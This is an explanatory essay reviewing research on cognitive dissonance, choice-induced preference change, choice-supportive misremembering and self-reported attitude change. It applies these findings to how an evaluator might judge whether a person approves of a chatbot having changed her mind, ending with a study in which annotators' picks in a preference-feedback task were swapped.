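In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith published an experiment in which people acted against their own opinions for either a small reward or a large one. Someone paid a lot to do this can tell herself she did it for the money, but someone paid very little can't. If Festinger is right, the person paid little will feel more discomfort, and may ease it by deciding that she partly meant what she said. Researchers who ran early experiments of this kind reported that smaller rewards changed people's opinions more, although one might expect people to warm to an opinion that earned them more.

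Bem's theory can explain this without assuming that people feel any discomfort. An observer who sees someone praise a thing for a large fee learns little about that person's real opinion, but if the fee is tiny, the observer will probably assume that the praise is sincere. People may draw the same conclusions from their own behavior.

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt instead of the reward. In the usual version of this procedure, which psychologists call induced compliance, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researcher reminds some of them that they can refuse and tells the others to begin. Students who agreed freely can't blame the researcher for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their views further towards the essay's position.

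Psychologists often report the size of such an effect as Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within the groups vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, estimated the effect of free choice in induced compliance at 0.51 and 0.81. A 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found an effect of 2.40, but it had only ten students in each group.

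### The same essay in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, adapted Croyle and Cooper's experiment and ran it with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They fixed the method and the main analyses before collecting data, so they couldn't adjust either to suit the results.

At 37 of the laboratories, students filled in a survey about university policies at least a week before the experiment. In one question, they rated how far they agreed that their university should raise tuition fees, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 9 ("strongly agree"). Two laboratories used a different unpopular policy, such as classes at six in the morning.

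In the experiment, students read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase in fees. They were told that it already had enough arguments against the increase and now wanted arguments in favour. The experimenter told one group to start writing. A second group heard that taking part was completely voluntary, agreed aloud, and signed a form saying whether the committee could have their arguments. A third group was also reminded that they could refuse, but was asked to suggest other topics for future committees to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then rated the fee increase again.

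The table gives the average for each group. The "before" and "change" rows include only students who had filled in the earlier survey.

| | Essay for the increase, free to refuse | Essay for the increase, told to write | Essay on other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
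| Support for the increase after (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. After the essay, the *d* between the first two groups was −0.03, with a 95% range from −0.10 to 0.04. Vaidis and colleagues also found no effect of free choice when they analyzed the change in support, used a longer set of questions, or left out students who hadn't followed the instructions. The data on the change in support are consistent with an effect of at most about 0.2 points on the nine-point scale.

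Students who argued for the fee increase ended up 0.46 points more favourable to it than those who wrote about other topics, a small effect (*d* = 0.26). They were still firmly against higher fees, at 2.6 out of 9. Those who wrote about other topics had also shifted since the earlier survey, about half as far, so about half of the first group's shift can't have come from arguing for the increase.

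### Was the "low choice" group free after all?

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend dissonance theory, objected that students who were told to write still rated their freedom at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt free enough to experience dissonance, both groups would have changed their opinions and comparing them would show nothing. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that among students who had argued for the increase, those who felt freer also favoured it more afterwards.

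The replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They found 61 earlier studies that reported how free people felt. In most of these, the low-choice group felt less free than the students in the replication, as the critics had claimed. In nine, the low-choice group felt freer than those students, and the researchers still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. As for the reanalysis, students who strongly oppose higher fees may both feel less free when they have to argue for them and be harder to persuade. How free students felt would then be correlated with their opinions without one causing the other.

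The objection can't be ruled out, but it works only if dissonance is nearly all-or-nothing and even the students who were told to write felt free enough to pass the threshold. The reminder raised how free people felt by two points out of nine. If dissonance grew steadily with freedom, a difference that large should have had some effect. Sleegers and colleagues note that dissonance researchers have never agreed on whether such a threshold exists.

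The older evidence is also much weaker than one would expect from the number of experiments. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 induced-compliance studies that used essays and varied choice. Apart from their own, the studies had a median of 13.5 people per group and a maximum of 70. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, a typical size in social psychology. Small studies can detect only very large effects, so if journals mostly publish studies that find an effect, the published average will be far too high.

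Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, and they tested only one of the designs researchers use to study it. Stronger commitments might have stronger effects. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses research on military conscription, fraternity hazing and groups whose prophecies failed. These required far more of people than five minutes at a keyboard, but it is harder to know what caused any change in their attitudes.

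### Why did the essay have any effect?

Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect could be dissonance. Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency, and students who argued against their own opinion were inconsistent whether or not they felt free to choose. These students also reported more discomfort and conflict than students who wrote about other topics. Vaidis and colleagues think this counts against self-perception as the explanation, because self-perception doesn't involve unpleasant feelings.

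But it shows only that the task was unpleasant. If the unpleasantness caused the change of opinion, adjusting for how conflicted students felt should have shrunk the difference between those who argued for the increase and those who didn't. Instead, it grew from 0.46 to 0.63 points. Among the students who argued freely for the increase, those who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to it. Perhaps the students who hated the idea of higher fees found the essay most unpleasant and were the least willing to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they hadn't designed the experiment to test the role of feelings.

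The students may simply have persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes looking for reasons to raise tuition fees may find one she hadn't thought of, for example that the university could hire more teachers. This could also partly explain why people who argued for a false answer moved further towards it than people who only read it aloud.

The explanation matters for Ruth because self-persuasion isn't always a mistake. If she read about rents to prepare for the meeting and found a good argument for the policy, she has a better reason to be glad than before. She has no better reason if she is glad only because it would be embarrassing to have spoken for something she doubts. The replication's results can't be used to distinguish these cases, and a researcher who knew only that Ruth's approval had risen since the meeting couldn't distinguish them either.

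The students who were told to write changed their views as much as those who were free to refuse. This undercuts the reason the traditional theory gave evaluators to worry less about people who had defended a view only because someone told them to. If a chatbot asks Ruth to list three reasons for allowing apartment blocks, the exercise may make her slightly more favourable to them even if she thinks of it as a chore.

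### Rating, choosing and rating again

Dissonance might also follow an ordinary choice between two good options, because the person has to accept the flaws of the option she chose and give up what she liked about the other. She can ease the discomfort by deciding that the chosen option is better than she had thought, or that the rejected one is worse.

In 1956, Jack Brehm tested whether people like an option more after choosing it, using the free-choice design. People rate a set of items, such as household goods, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Over the following decades, researchers repeatedly found that ratings of the chosen item rose and ratings of the rejected item fell. They took this "spreading" as evidence that choosing had changed what people liked. Spreading differs from remembering the chosen option as better than it was, because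 people give the second rating with the item in front of them or its name in mind.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that spreading can appear even if nobody's liking changes, because ratings are imprecise. A person can give two items the same rating although she likes one more, and her choice then helps to reveal which.

Suppose someone rates two posters at 6 out of 10. Her true liking is 6.5 for one and 5.5 for the other, but on this occasion the first came out a little low and the second a little high. When she has to choose, she takes the better poster 80% of the time. Her later ratings will be right on average. So the expected second rating of whichever poster she chose is

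$$0.8 \times 6.5 + 0.2 \times 5.5 = 6.3$$

and the expected second rating of the one she rejected is

$$0.8 \times 5.5 + 0.2 \times 6.5 = 5.7$$

She first rated the two posters equally, and her ratings now differ by 0.6 points. A researcher would conclude that choosing had made her like one more and the other less, but her true liking for them stayed at 6.5 and 5.5.

More generally, if the true difference between two equally rated items is *D*, and the person picks the better one with probability *p*, the expected gap is

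$$(2p - 1) \times D$$

The gap disappears if people choose at random (*p* = 0.5), or if equal ratings always mean equal liking (*D* = 0). Neither is likely in a normal experiment.

### Why a comparison group didn't help

Brehm and his successors used comparison groups, but the usual ones have the same flaw. People in one such group rate the items twice without choosing in between. Since these people have no chosen item, researchers measured how much the gap grew between the item first rated higher and the other item. To make the groups comparable, they left out anyone who had chosen the lower-rated item, about a quarter of the people who made a choice.

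Chen and Risen use an example to show the effect of excluding people who choose the item they ranked lower. Jane and John both rank one item seventh and another ninth. Jane then chooses her seventh-ranked item, and John chooses his ninth. John's choice suggests that he never preferred the seventh item by much, if at all, so the two items may well swap places when he ranks them again. By excluding John, researchers remove someone likely to show the opposite of spreading, while people like him remain in the comparison group because nobody asked them to choose.

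Researchers also commonly use as a comparison an easy choice between an item the person likes and one she doesn't. Dissonance theory predicts little spreading here, because she has hardly anything to regret, and that is what researchers found. But the artifact would lead to the same result. If someone rates one poster at 9 and another at 3, her choice adds little to what the ratings already show about her preference.

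Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated thousands of experiments in which participants' liking never changed. The difficult choices produced spreading, and the easy ones produced almost none. When both items were attractive, the rejected one's rating mostly fell, and when both were unattractive, the chosen one's rating mostly rose. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because rejecting something good or choosing something bad should be uncomfortable. Decades of results that seemed to fit the theory in detail would therefore look much the same if it were false.

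In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi report an error in Chen and Risen's general proof, though they recover part of the result. The problem doesn't depend on that proof, because the poster example needs only arithmetic, and real participants also produce spreading that their choices can't have caused.

### Choosing last, or choosing blind

Chen and Risen found that ratings of chosen and rejected items spread apart even when people chose last. One group rated the items, chose, and rated them again, as usual. The other rated them twice and then chose, so the choice couldn't have affected either rating, but it still revealed which item people preferred. When Chen and Risen sorted the second group's ratings by these later choices, the chosen items had risen relative to the rejected ones between the first rating and the second.

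Researchers can use this second group to estimate the artifact and subtract it. In the poster example, the expected gap would be 0.6 even for people who chose last. If people who chose between the two ratings had a gap of 0.9, choosing would account for the other 0.3.

In Chen and Risen's first experiment, no spreading remained after this subtraction. They then made the choice matter more to participants and found a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). In a brain-scanning study using the same method, Izuma and colleagues found more spreading when people chose before the second rating than when they chose after it. Activity in a brain area that responds to rewards followed the same pattern, so the change was probably not just in how people used the rating scale.

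A different solution is to make sure that people's choices can't reflect their preferences. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that they would see the names of two holiday destinations too briefly to read, and that they could choose between them unconsciously. The screen actually showed a string of nonsense letters for two milliseconds. The participants were choosing blind, so *p* was 0.5 and the artifact disappeared. Their ratings of the destinations they believed they had chosen still rose afterwards. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change.

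*I Choose, Therefore I Like* used the same method with faces and found that people's liking for the "chosen" face rose, while their liking for the other face didn't fall. When people had to pick the face they liked less, neither rating changed, and picking the rounder face didn't raise liking either. So selecting something seems to raise liking only when people select it as the one they like.

This pattern suits Bem's theory quite well. Someone who believes that her unconscious mind picked Greece over Thailand can take this as evidence of her tastes, which she can't do if a computer picked Greece. Bem's theory has more trouble explaining why the effect on faces persisted after people were told that the choices had been random, since they then had no reason to infer anything from them. Festinger's theory doesn't obviously explain this either, because people have no need to justify a choice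 they didn't make.

### How large is the effect?

Izuma and Murayama combined the four experiments they thought had dealt with the artifact properly, and estimated the effect at *d* = 0.26, with a 95% range from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis that hadn't corrected for the artifact estimated it at 0.61.

Researchers have since run many more corrected experiments. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants, and found a *d* of 0.40 (range 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated the result. This is the best evidence that choosing something can make people like it more.

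However, these experiments were also small, averaging about 51 people each. The meta-analyses of induced compliance had found even larger effects, but the effect of choice vanished when 39 laboratories tested it together. Tests for missing studies aren't very sensitive, so Enisman and colleagues' result doesn't guarantee that the free-choice effect would survive a similar test. A large experiment with a plan fixed in advance would be more convincing.

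Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a large experiment of this kind with money, though it tested the narrower claim that choosing something makes people choose it again, even when the first choice was too easy to involve any dissonance. For example, one lottery offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Half of the participants first saw it next to a plainly worse lottery, such as one with the same prizes but a smaller chance of the larger one, so they chose it. The others saw it next to a plainly better one, so they rejected it. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one with different strengths, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. Participants did this for eight lotteries and knew they would receive the winnings from one of their choices.

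If choosing a lottery makes it more attractive, people who had chosen the original lotteries should have picked them more often in the second round than people who had rejected them. The 586 people in the analysis picked them almost equally often, averaging 6.05 times out of eight if they had chosen them before and 6.02 if they had rejected them. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports no change in preferences in an experiment that specifically asked people to compare the items.

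The lottery result is good evidence that choosing doesn't automatically make people like things more. It is weaker evidence about difficult choices, which are the ones that should cause dissonance. When a lottery's prizes and odds are on the screen, people also have little need to infer their feelings about it from their past behaviour. Ruth's opinion of the housing policy is more like an opinion of a holiday destination. She has to weigh rents against parking with no obvious way to compare them, so there is more room for her behaviour to influence what she thinks.

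It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. In a later study, Sharot and colleagues reported that people's preferences for holiday destinations were still different about three years after they chose. But Izuma and Murayama point out that the comparison choices were made three years after the original ones, when people may have been choosing more or less carefully. The study also didn't report a significant difference from the comparison condition after three years. So there is reasonable evidence that choosing changes ratings within a session, but much less that the change would last the few days between Ruth's speech and the researcher's visit.

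### Ruth's speech

Suppose the researcher asks Ruth to rate how glad she is about the change, from 0 to 100. None of these experiments measured approval of a change of mind, but they give a rough idea of how much her speech could have raised her rating.

Arguing for higher fees moved students by 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 9, or about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For the free-choice experiments, the conversion depends on how much people's ratings vary. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a *d* of 0.26 is about 5 points and a *d* of 0.40 is 8. These free-choice estimates may be too high for Ruth, because spreading usually combines a rise for the chosen item with a fall for the rejected one, and she is giving only one rating.

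A reasonable guess is therefore 5 to 10 points. An effect of that size could raise a rating from 47 to 54, which would matter if the evaluator counted everyone above 50 as approving, but it couldn't turn strong regret into strong approval. It is also much smaller than the 35 points by which the conversation moved Ruth's opinion, so dissonance over her speech is unlikely to explain most of a very high rating.

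These are averages, and some people probably move much further than others. Speaking in front of one's neighbours is also a bigger commitment than typing three paragraphs for a committee, so dissonance theory predicts a bigger effect, and this may be true. But the experiments that seemed to show very large effects mostly had a dozen people in each group, so they give little support for a much higher figure.

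An evaluator who tried to measure the effect by comparing people who had spoken at meetings with people who hadn't could repeat the mistake in the free-choice experiments. Suppose many people, like Ruth, score 65 after talking to the chatbot, but the scale is imprecise, and half of them have a true score of 70 and the other half 60. Of those at 70, 80% later speak for the policy, compared with 20% of those at 60. If the evaluator measures everyone's support again a week later, the speakers will average 68 and the others 62, even if speaking has changed nobody's mind.

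That 6-point gap is as large as the effect of the students' essays. If people who support the policy more are also happier that they changed their minds, the speakers will report more approval as well. To find out whether speaking caused any of it, the evaluator would have to choose at random whom to invite to speak, then compare everyone invited, including those who declined, with everyone not invited.

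## Choice-supportive memory and misremembered earlier views

Ruth's speech may have raised her opinion of the housing policy. But when she says she is glad she changed her mind, she is also comparing her new view with the one she gave up. She can rely only on memory for the old view's merits and how firmly she held it, and people misremember both.

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to remember chosen options as better than they were and rejected options as worse. It is a factual error, unlike coming to like the chosen option more. Suppose the chatbot told Ruth that apartment blocks would shorten commutes and that keeping the single houses would save the old trees on the street. If she cares less about trees after changing her mind, her tastes have changed, but she hasn't made a mistake. If she recalls the chatbot saying that the trees would survive the apartment blocks, her memory is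 wrong, and an evaluator can show this from the transcript.

### Which roommate had the car?

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to make imaginary choices between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates. Each option came with a list of good and bad features, five of each for the roommates. One roommate, from England, was good at resolving conflicts but often passed out drunk at parties. The other, from California, was happy to lend people a car but left dirty laundry around the room.

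After 5 or 45 minutes of other tasks, the students who had chosen between the roommates saw all 20 features again, mixed with six new ones. For each feature, they said whether it had belonged to the English roommate, the Californian or neither.

Mather and colleagues then worked out how far each person's answers favoured one option, A, over the other, B:

$$(P_A + N_B) - (N_A + P_B)$$

Here $P_A$ is the proportion of positive features the person assigned to A, $N_B$ is the proportion of negative features assigned to B, and so on. Leaving the new features aside, someone with a perfect memory would score 0, because each roommate had half of the positive features and half of the negative ones. Someone who assigned six of the ten positive features and four of the ten negative ones to A, and the rest to B, would score (0.6 + 0.6) − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

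This score alone doesn't measure bias, because everyone might remember A's good features better, whichever option they chose. So the researchers subtracted the scenario's average from each score, divided the result by the standard deviation, and reversed the sign for people who had chosen B. If the average was 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.6, a score of 0.4 would become 0.5 for someone who chose A and −0.5 for someone who chose B. The final scores average above zero only if people who chose A remembered A more favourably than people who chose B did.

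| | People | Delay | All features | Good features | Bad features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 min | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 45 min | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Roommates, first group | 77 | 45 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Roommates, second group | 172 | 5 min | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Roommates, rejecting one | 207 | 5 min | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

People in the last row crossed out the roommate they didn't want instead of circling the one they did, and they still favoured the one they had kept. In every row, the bias was stronger for good features than for bad ones. People remembered bad features more accurately, which left less room for bias.

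The participants' memories were mostly right. When they correctly recognised a feature as one they had seen, they assigned it to the right option 74–87% of the time if it was good and 84–95% of the time if it was bad. But they took the test within an hour, whereas Ruth is answering a week later.

### Filling in the gaps

A positive score doesn't prove that choosing distorted anyone's memory. Someone might have chosen the Californian because she noticed the car, and remembered the car later because she had paid attention to it. But attention can't explain how people treated features that first appeared in the test, such as "interesting to talk to" or "snores at night". When people wrongly thought they had seen one before, they tended to assign it to an option in a way that favoured their choice. This tendency was statistically significant in three of the five groups, so at least part of the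 bias seems to arise when people try to remember.

Mather and colleagues suggest that people fill gaps in memory by inference. If Ruth remembers that one of the roommates had a car but not which one, she may assume that she picked the better roommate and infer that the car probably belonged to that person. This rule is sensible in ordinary life. If the apartment someone chose had eight good features and the one she rejected had four, a good feature she can't place belonged to the chosen apartment two times out of three. The rule caused errors in the experiment because the researchers gave both options the same number of good features.

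The bias may therefore cause fewer errors outside the laboratory. But the rule works for Ruth only if the better arguments supported her new view. If the developer's chatbot changed her mind by other means, she will still credit that view with any good argument whose side she can't remember, and she will remember the case for it as stronger than it was.

### Four kinds of error

Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed the experiments on this bias and sorted the errors into four types. Ruth could make any of them about her conversation:

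| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misattribution | She remembers saving the trees as an advantage of the apartment blocks |
| Fact distortion | The chatbot said rents would fall by 5%, and she remembers 10% |
| False memory | She remembers the chatbot saying the streets would be quieter, which it never did |
| Selective forgetting | She remembers the shorter commutes and forgets the lost parking |

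Lind and colleagues consider the evidence for misattribution solid when researchers use recognition tests, in which people see a feature and say where it came from. They find the evidence much weaker for the other three types and for other kinds of test. The only study in their review that relied on free recall, in which people list whatever they can remember, found no bias. Asking Ruth what the chatbot said tests free recall, so the roommate results may not apply. They apply better if the researcher asks her whether the trees were a point for or against the apartment blocks.

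The bias could affect Ruth even if she didn't choose her new view the way people choose a roommate, and just found herself persuaded. Lind and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received an option instead of choosing one. Those who believed it had been selected in their best interest remembered it as favourably as people who had chosen for themselves, while the other recipients showed no such bias. If this carries over to opinions, believing that the chatbot was acting in her best interest may be enough to bias Ruth's memory.

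What an interviewer asks first might also matter. In another experiment in the review, younger adults showed more bias if they had first thought about how they felt about the options, although they remembered the features just as well. So a researcher who wants to know what the chatbot told Ruth should probably ask her that before asking how she feels about the conversation.

### Remembering a choice one never made

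If people fill gaps in memory by reasoning from what they chose, they should make the same errors about an option they only think they chose. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather (2007) tested this with two experiments. In the first, 80 students made five choices, including one between cars and one between apartments, and came back two days later. Fifty of them misremembered at least one choice, naming the option they had rejected. They then assigned more of the good features to that option than to the one they had actually chosen. Their bias towards the option they thought they had chosen was at least as strong when they were wrong about the choice (0.56) as when they were right (0.28), and the difference could be due to chance.

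This could have happened without any false belief distorting their memories. Someone who vividly remembers one car's faults may conclude both that she rejected it and that the other car had most of the good features. In the second experiment, Henkel and Mather therefore gave participants false beliefs about some of their choices. When 61 students returned after a week, one option in each pair was already circled, and the experimenter told them they had chosen it. In two of the five pairs, the circled option was the one they had rejected.

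Only four students said they thought they had chosen differently. Henkel and Mather excluded them, along with nine who hadn't given reasons for the supposed choices. The other 48 showed a bias of 0.50 towards options they had rejected but believed they had chosen, compared with 0.47 towards options they had actually chosen. They also rated how clearly they remembered making each choice on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.3 for the false choices and 3.5 for the real ones.

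The students also rated how vividly they remembered each feature. They gave higher ratings to features they had assigned in favour of the supposed choice, even when they had never seen those features. So if Ruth says she clearly remembers the chatbot making a good point for the apartment blocks, her clear memory is weak evidence that it did.

The choices were imaginary, and Mather and colleagues expect people to remember important decisions in more detail, which would make such errors less likely. Some students may also have privately doubted the circled options but gone along with them. Still, the experiment suggests how a mistake in the record could spread. If the researcher tells Ruth that she went from 80 to 40, and she believes it, she may start to remember the chatbot's best points as points against the apartment blocks. Her account of the conversation would then match the false scores,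 and the researcher might wrongly take this as confirmation.

### What false feedback does to memory

Henkel and Mather's participants heard about the false choice a week after making the real one, whereas in a choice blindness experiment the false feedback comes within seconds. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, tested what people remember after such feedback. At Lund, 37 students chose one face from each of 36 pairs, and eight times the program showed them the wrong face as their choice. They reported 62.8% of the swaps by clicking a button.

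After spending about 15 minutes on another task, the students saw one face from each pair next to a similar face they had never seen. They picked the one they recognised, then said whether it was the face they had originally chosen.

| | Recognised the face | Correctly said whether they had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 88.9% | 78.1% |
| Swap they reported | 92.5% | 72.6% |
| Swap they didn't report | 89.1% | 43.6% |

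People who missed a swap no longer knew which face they had picked, but they recognised the faces as well as anyone. This counts against the idea that they missed the swap because they had never stored the faces in enough detail. They recognised the face they had originally chosen 83.6% of the time, even though they had seen it for only two seconds.

Pärnamets and colleagues point out that 43.6% is worse than guessing, which would make sense if people were remembering the false feedback instead of their choice. But the figure comes from only about 110 trials, so the margin of error is at least 9 percentage points, and people may have done no worse than guessing. The drop from 78.1% is much more certain. Some of the drop may not be due to the feedback, though, because people may miss more swaps on choices they would have remembered badly anyway.

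False feedback doesn't always have this effect. Pärnamets and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people received false feedback about their numerical ratings of faces and later recalled the original ratings as accurately as before. Ruth's 65 is also a rating on a numerical scale, so it would be rash to assume she would forget it.

Eyewitnesses report facts, which give them more to remember than a preference does. In *Memory blindness*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2016) showed people slideshows of crimes. In one experiment, people then reported details of what they had seen, and in another they picked a suspect from a lineup. The researchers later gave them altered versions of their own reports and tested their memories again. According to Scientific American, the main finding was that people can fail to notice that someone has changed their statement, and may come to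 remember the false version. The magazine puts the number of people in the first experiment at 186.

An AI system can accidentally do something similar to a user. If Ruth asks the chatbot to summarise their conversation and it wrongly writes that she called parking a minor issue, she may take the summary as a record of what she said. When the researcher asks her about it a week later, she could be remembering the summary rather than the conversation.

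### What one used to think

Ruth also has to remember her starting score of 30, and the evidence suggests a different error there. Bem and McConnell (1970) found that people whose beliefs had changed recalled the old belief as close to the new one. Goethals and Reckman (1973) and Wolfe and Williams (2018) found the same. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) cites studies that followed people over time and found that they tend to remember their past attitudes as more consistent with their present ones than they really were.

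People can also overestimate how much they have changed. Graham and Coppock note that people tend to exaggerate how much their personalities have improved over the years, and they quote a review concluding that people sometimes miss real changes and sometimes see changes that did not happen.

One theory that Mather and colleagues draw on could explain both errors. According to this theory, people reconstruct an old attitude rather than recall it, starting from what they think now and adjusting for how much they think someone like them would have changed. Ruth may decide that she must always have been fairly open to apartment blocks if she thinks of herself as a person with settled views, or that she must have been strongly against them if she thinks of the conversation as a turning point. A researcher who asks whether she is glad the chatbot "changed her mind" may encourage her to see the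 conversation as a turning point.

A new attitude can even affect how people remember their own behaviour. Henkel and Mather describe an experiment in which researchers convinced people that frequent tooth brushing was harmful. These people then recalled brushing less often in the previous few weeks. Ruth might similarly forget how often she used to complain about parking.

This error is compatible with choice-supportive bias, although the two seem to conflict. Choice-supportive bias would make Ruth remember her old view as having less merit, while misremembering her attitude would make her think she had never quite held that view. She could do both, and remember opposition to the apartment blocks as a rather silly position that other people took.

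### Approving of ten points

Ruth moved from 30 to 65. If she recalls starting at 55, she thinks she moved 10 points, so when she says she is glad about the change, she is approving of a 10-point change rather than the recorded 35-point one.

More generally, if her memory closes a share *k* of the gap between her old view and her new one, she will remember a change of

$$(1 - k) \times 35$$

points. Recalling 55 closes 25 of the 35 points, so *k* is about 0.71. If *k* were 1, she would think she had always been at 65 and would have no change to approve of. If she exaggerated the change, *k* would be negative.

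The missing 25 points also include the midpoint of the scale. The evaluator's records show that the chatbot moved Ruth from opposing the policy to supporting it, but she remembers already leaning towards it and becoming a little surer. People may well mind having their position reversed more than having it strengthened, especially if a property developer was paying for the chatbot. Ruth approved of the milder change she remembers, so the evaluator still doesn't know whether she would approve of what happened.

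Forgetting may lower approval as well as inflate it. Someone embarrassed by her old opposition might be very grateful for a 35-point change but indifferent to a 10-point one. The clearer problem is that she is judging the wrong event, and the evaluator can't tell from her answer alone whether her approval is too high or too low.

The same error could mislead an evaluator who compares people. Suppose Omar also ended at 65 but actually started at 55. If both he and Ruth remember starting at 55, they may be equally glad, and the evaluator will find that people approve of large changes as readily as small ones. She might conclude that people don't mind how far a chatbot moves them, even though the people it moved furthest misremember where they started.

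Numbers are hard to remember, though. Ruth may not remember where she put the mark a week ago but still know that she was against the apartment blocks and worried about parking. If so, her guess of 55 reflects how she uses the scale more than how she remembers her opinion, and she may be judging how her opinion actually changed. To find out, the researcher would have to ask which side she was on or show her the recorded answer.

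### Asking how much something changed a view

Another option is to skip the old score and ask Ruth directly how much the chatbot changed her mind. Pollsters often ask this kind of question. Before Alabama's 2017 US Senate election, a polling firm asked voters whether sexual misconduct allegations against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Of the 575 respondents, 29% said "more likely".

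Graham and Coppock doubt that so many people warmed to Moore because of the allegations. They think many of his supporters used the question to say they supported him anyway. Psychologists call it response substitution when people answer the question they want to answer instead of the one the researcher asked.

To test how well people can report such changes, Graham and Coppock gave Americans a short profile of Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator. Some of them, chosen at random, also read that a Democratic colleague had accused him of sexual harassment. The researchers compared the two groups' support for Cornish on a seven-point scale to measure the accusation's actual average effect. They asked another group, who had all read about the accusation, whether it made them more or less likely to support him.

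A third method, which Graham and Coppock call the counterfactual format, asks two questions. People who have read about the accusation say how far they support Cornish, and then how far they would have supported him if they hadn't known about it. People who haven't read about it give their opinion, then read the accusation and answer again. The researcher subtracts one answer from the other.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
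|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to the direct question | Less likely (87%) | No change (57%) |
| Effect according to the counterfactual format | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Real average effect | 0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers to the direct question were almost the opposite of the truth. Democrats said that the accusation had put them off Cornish, but few of them would have supported him anyway. Republicans mostly said that it had made no difference, but it lowered their support for him by two points. The counterfactual format was more accurate, though Democrats still reported an effect that wasn't there, and Republicans reported only about half of the real one.

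Graham and Coppock repeated the comparison with other pieces of information. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* confirms that the direct question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of 20 cases, and the counterfactual format in 3. Some of the real effects were close to zero, so their measured direction was partly luck, but that made the test harder for both methods.

These people had read the information only moments before, so their difficulty was in working out what they would have thought without it, not in remembering an attitude from last week. Ruth has to do both, and she is more likely to get it wrong after a week in which she has also read the news and talked to her neighbours.

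Response substitution could also affect Ruth's answer about whether she is glad. She might say "yes, I'm glad it changed my mind" just to tell the researcher that she supports the apartment blocks. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, people who could first state their level of support were 10 percentage points less likely to report that the information had changed it. The experiments didn't measure how glad people were, but asking Ruth for her opinion of the policy first might similarly make her less likely to use the question about the change to express that opinion.

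In the counterfactual format, Ruth is asked what she would have thought without the chatbot, not what her earlier score was. This is arguably closer to gladness in Harman's sense, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Ruth had never opened the chatbot, she might have read a newspaper series about rents and moved from 30 to 50 on her own. The chatbot would then have added only 15 points, rather than the 35 on file or the 10 she remembers, and Ruth could reach that figure only by guessing what her view would have been.

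## Evidence from people working with AI systems

Most of the experiments so far used faces, jam or survey questions. Ruth changed her mind while talking to a chatbot. That could make it harder for her to report on the change, because the chatbot's words and ideas mix with her own, or easier, because the conversation leaves a transcript. Researchers have begun to study people who work with AI systems, and each study tests part of what Ruth has to get right: that her view changed, what it was before, what changed it, and whether she has any reason to approve of the new view other than that she now holds it.

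### Swapping an annotator's pick

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators compare two responses at a time and pick the better one. A program that scores responses, called a reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone swapped their picks.

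Wu recruited 50 people online. Each saw 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset made by Anthropic and picked the better response in each pair. On ten of the 20 trials, a new page then showed one response and asked them to explain why they had picked it. On four of these ten, the page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The page didn't label the response with a letter or show the other one.

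Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator wrote that the response was not the one they had picked. Annotators did so for 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 annotators never did. The rate is close to the 13% in the card trick, but that figure includes any sign of suspicion, so Wu's annotators might have done better by that standard.

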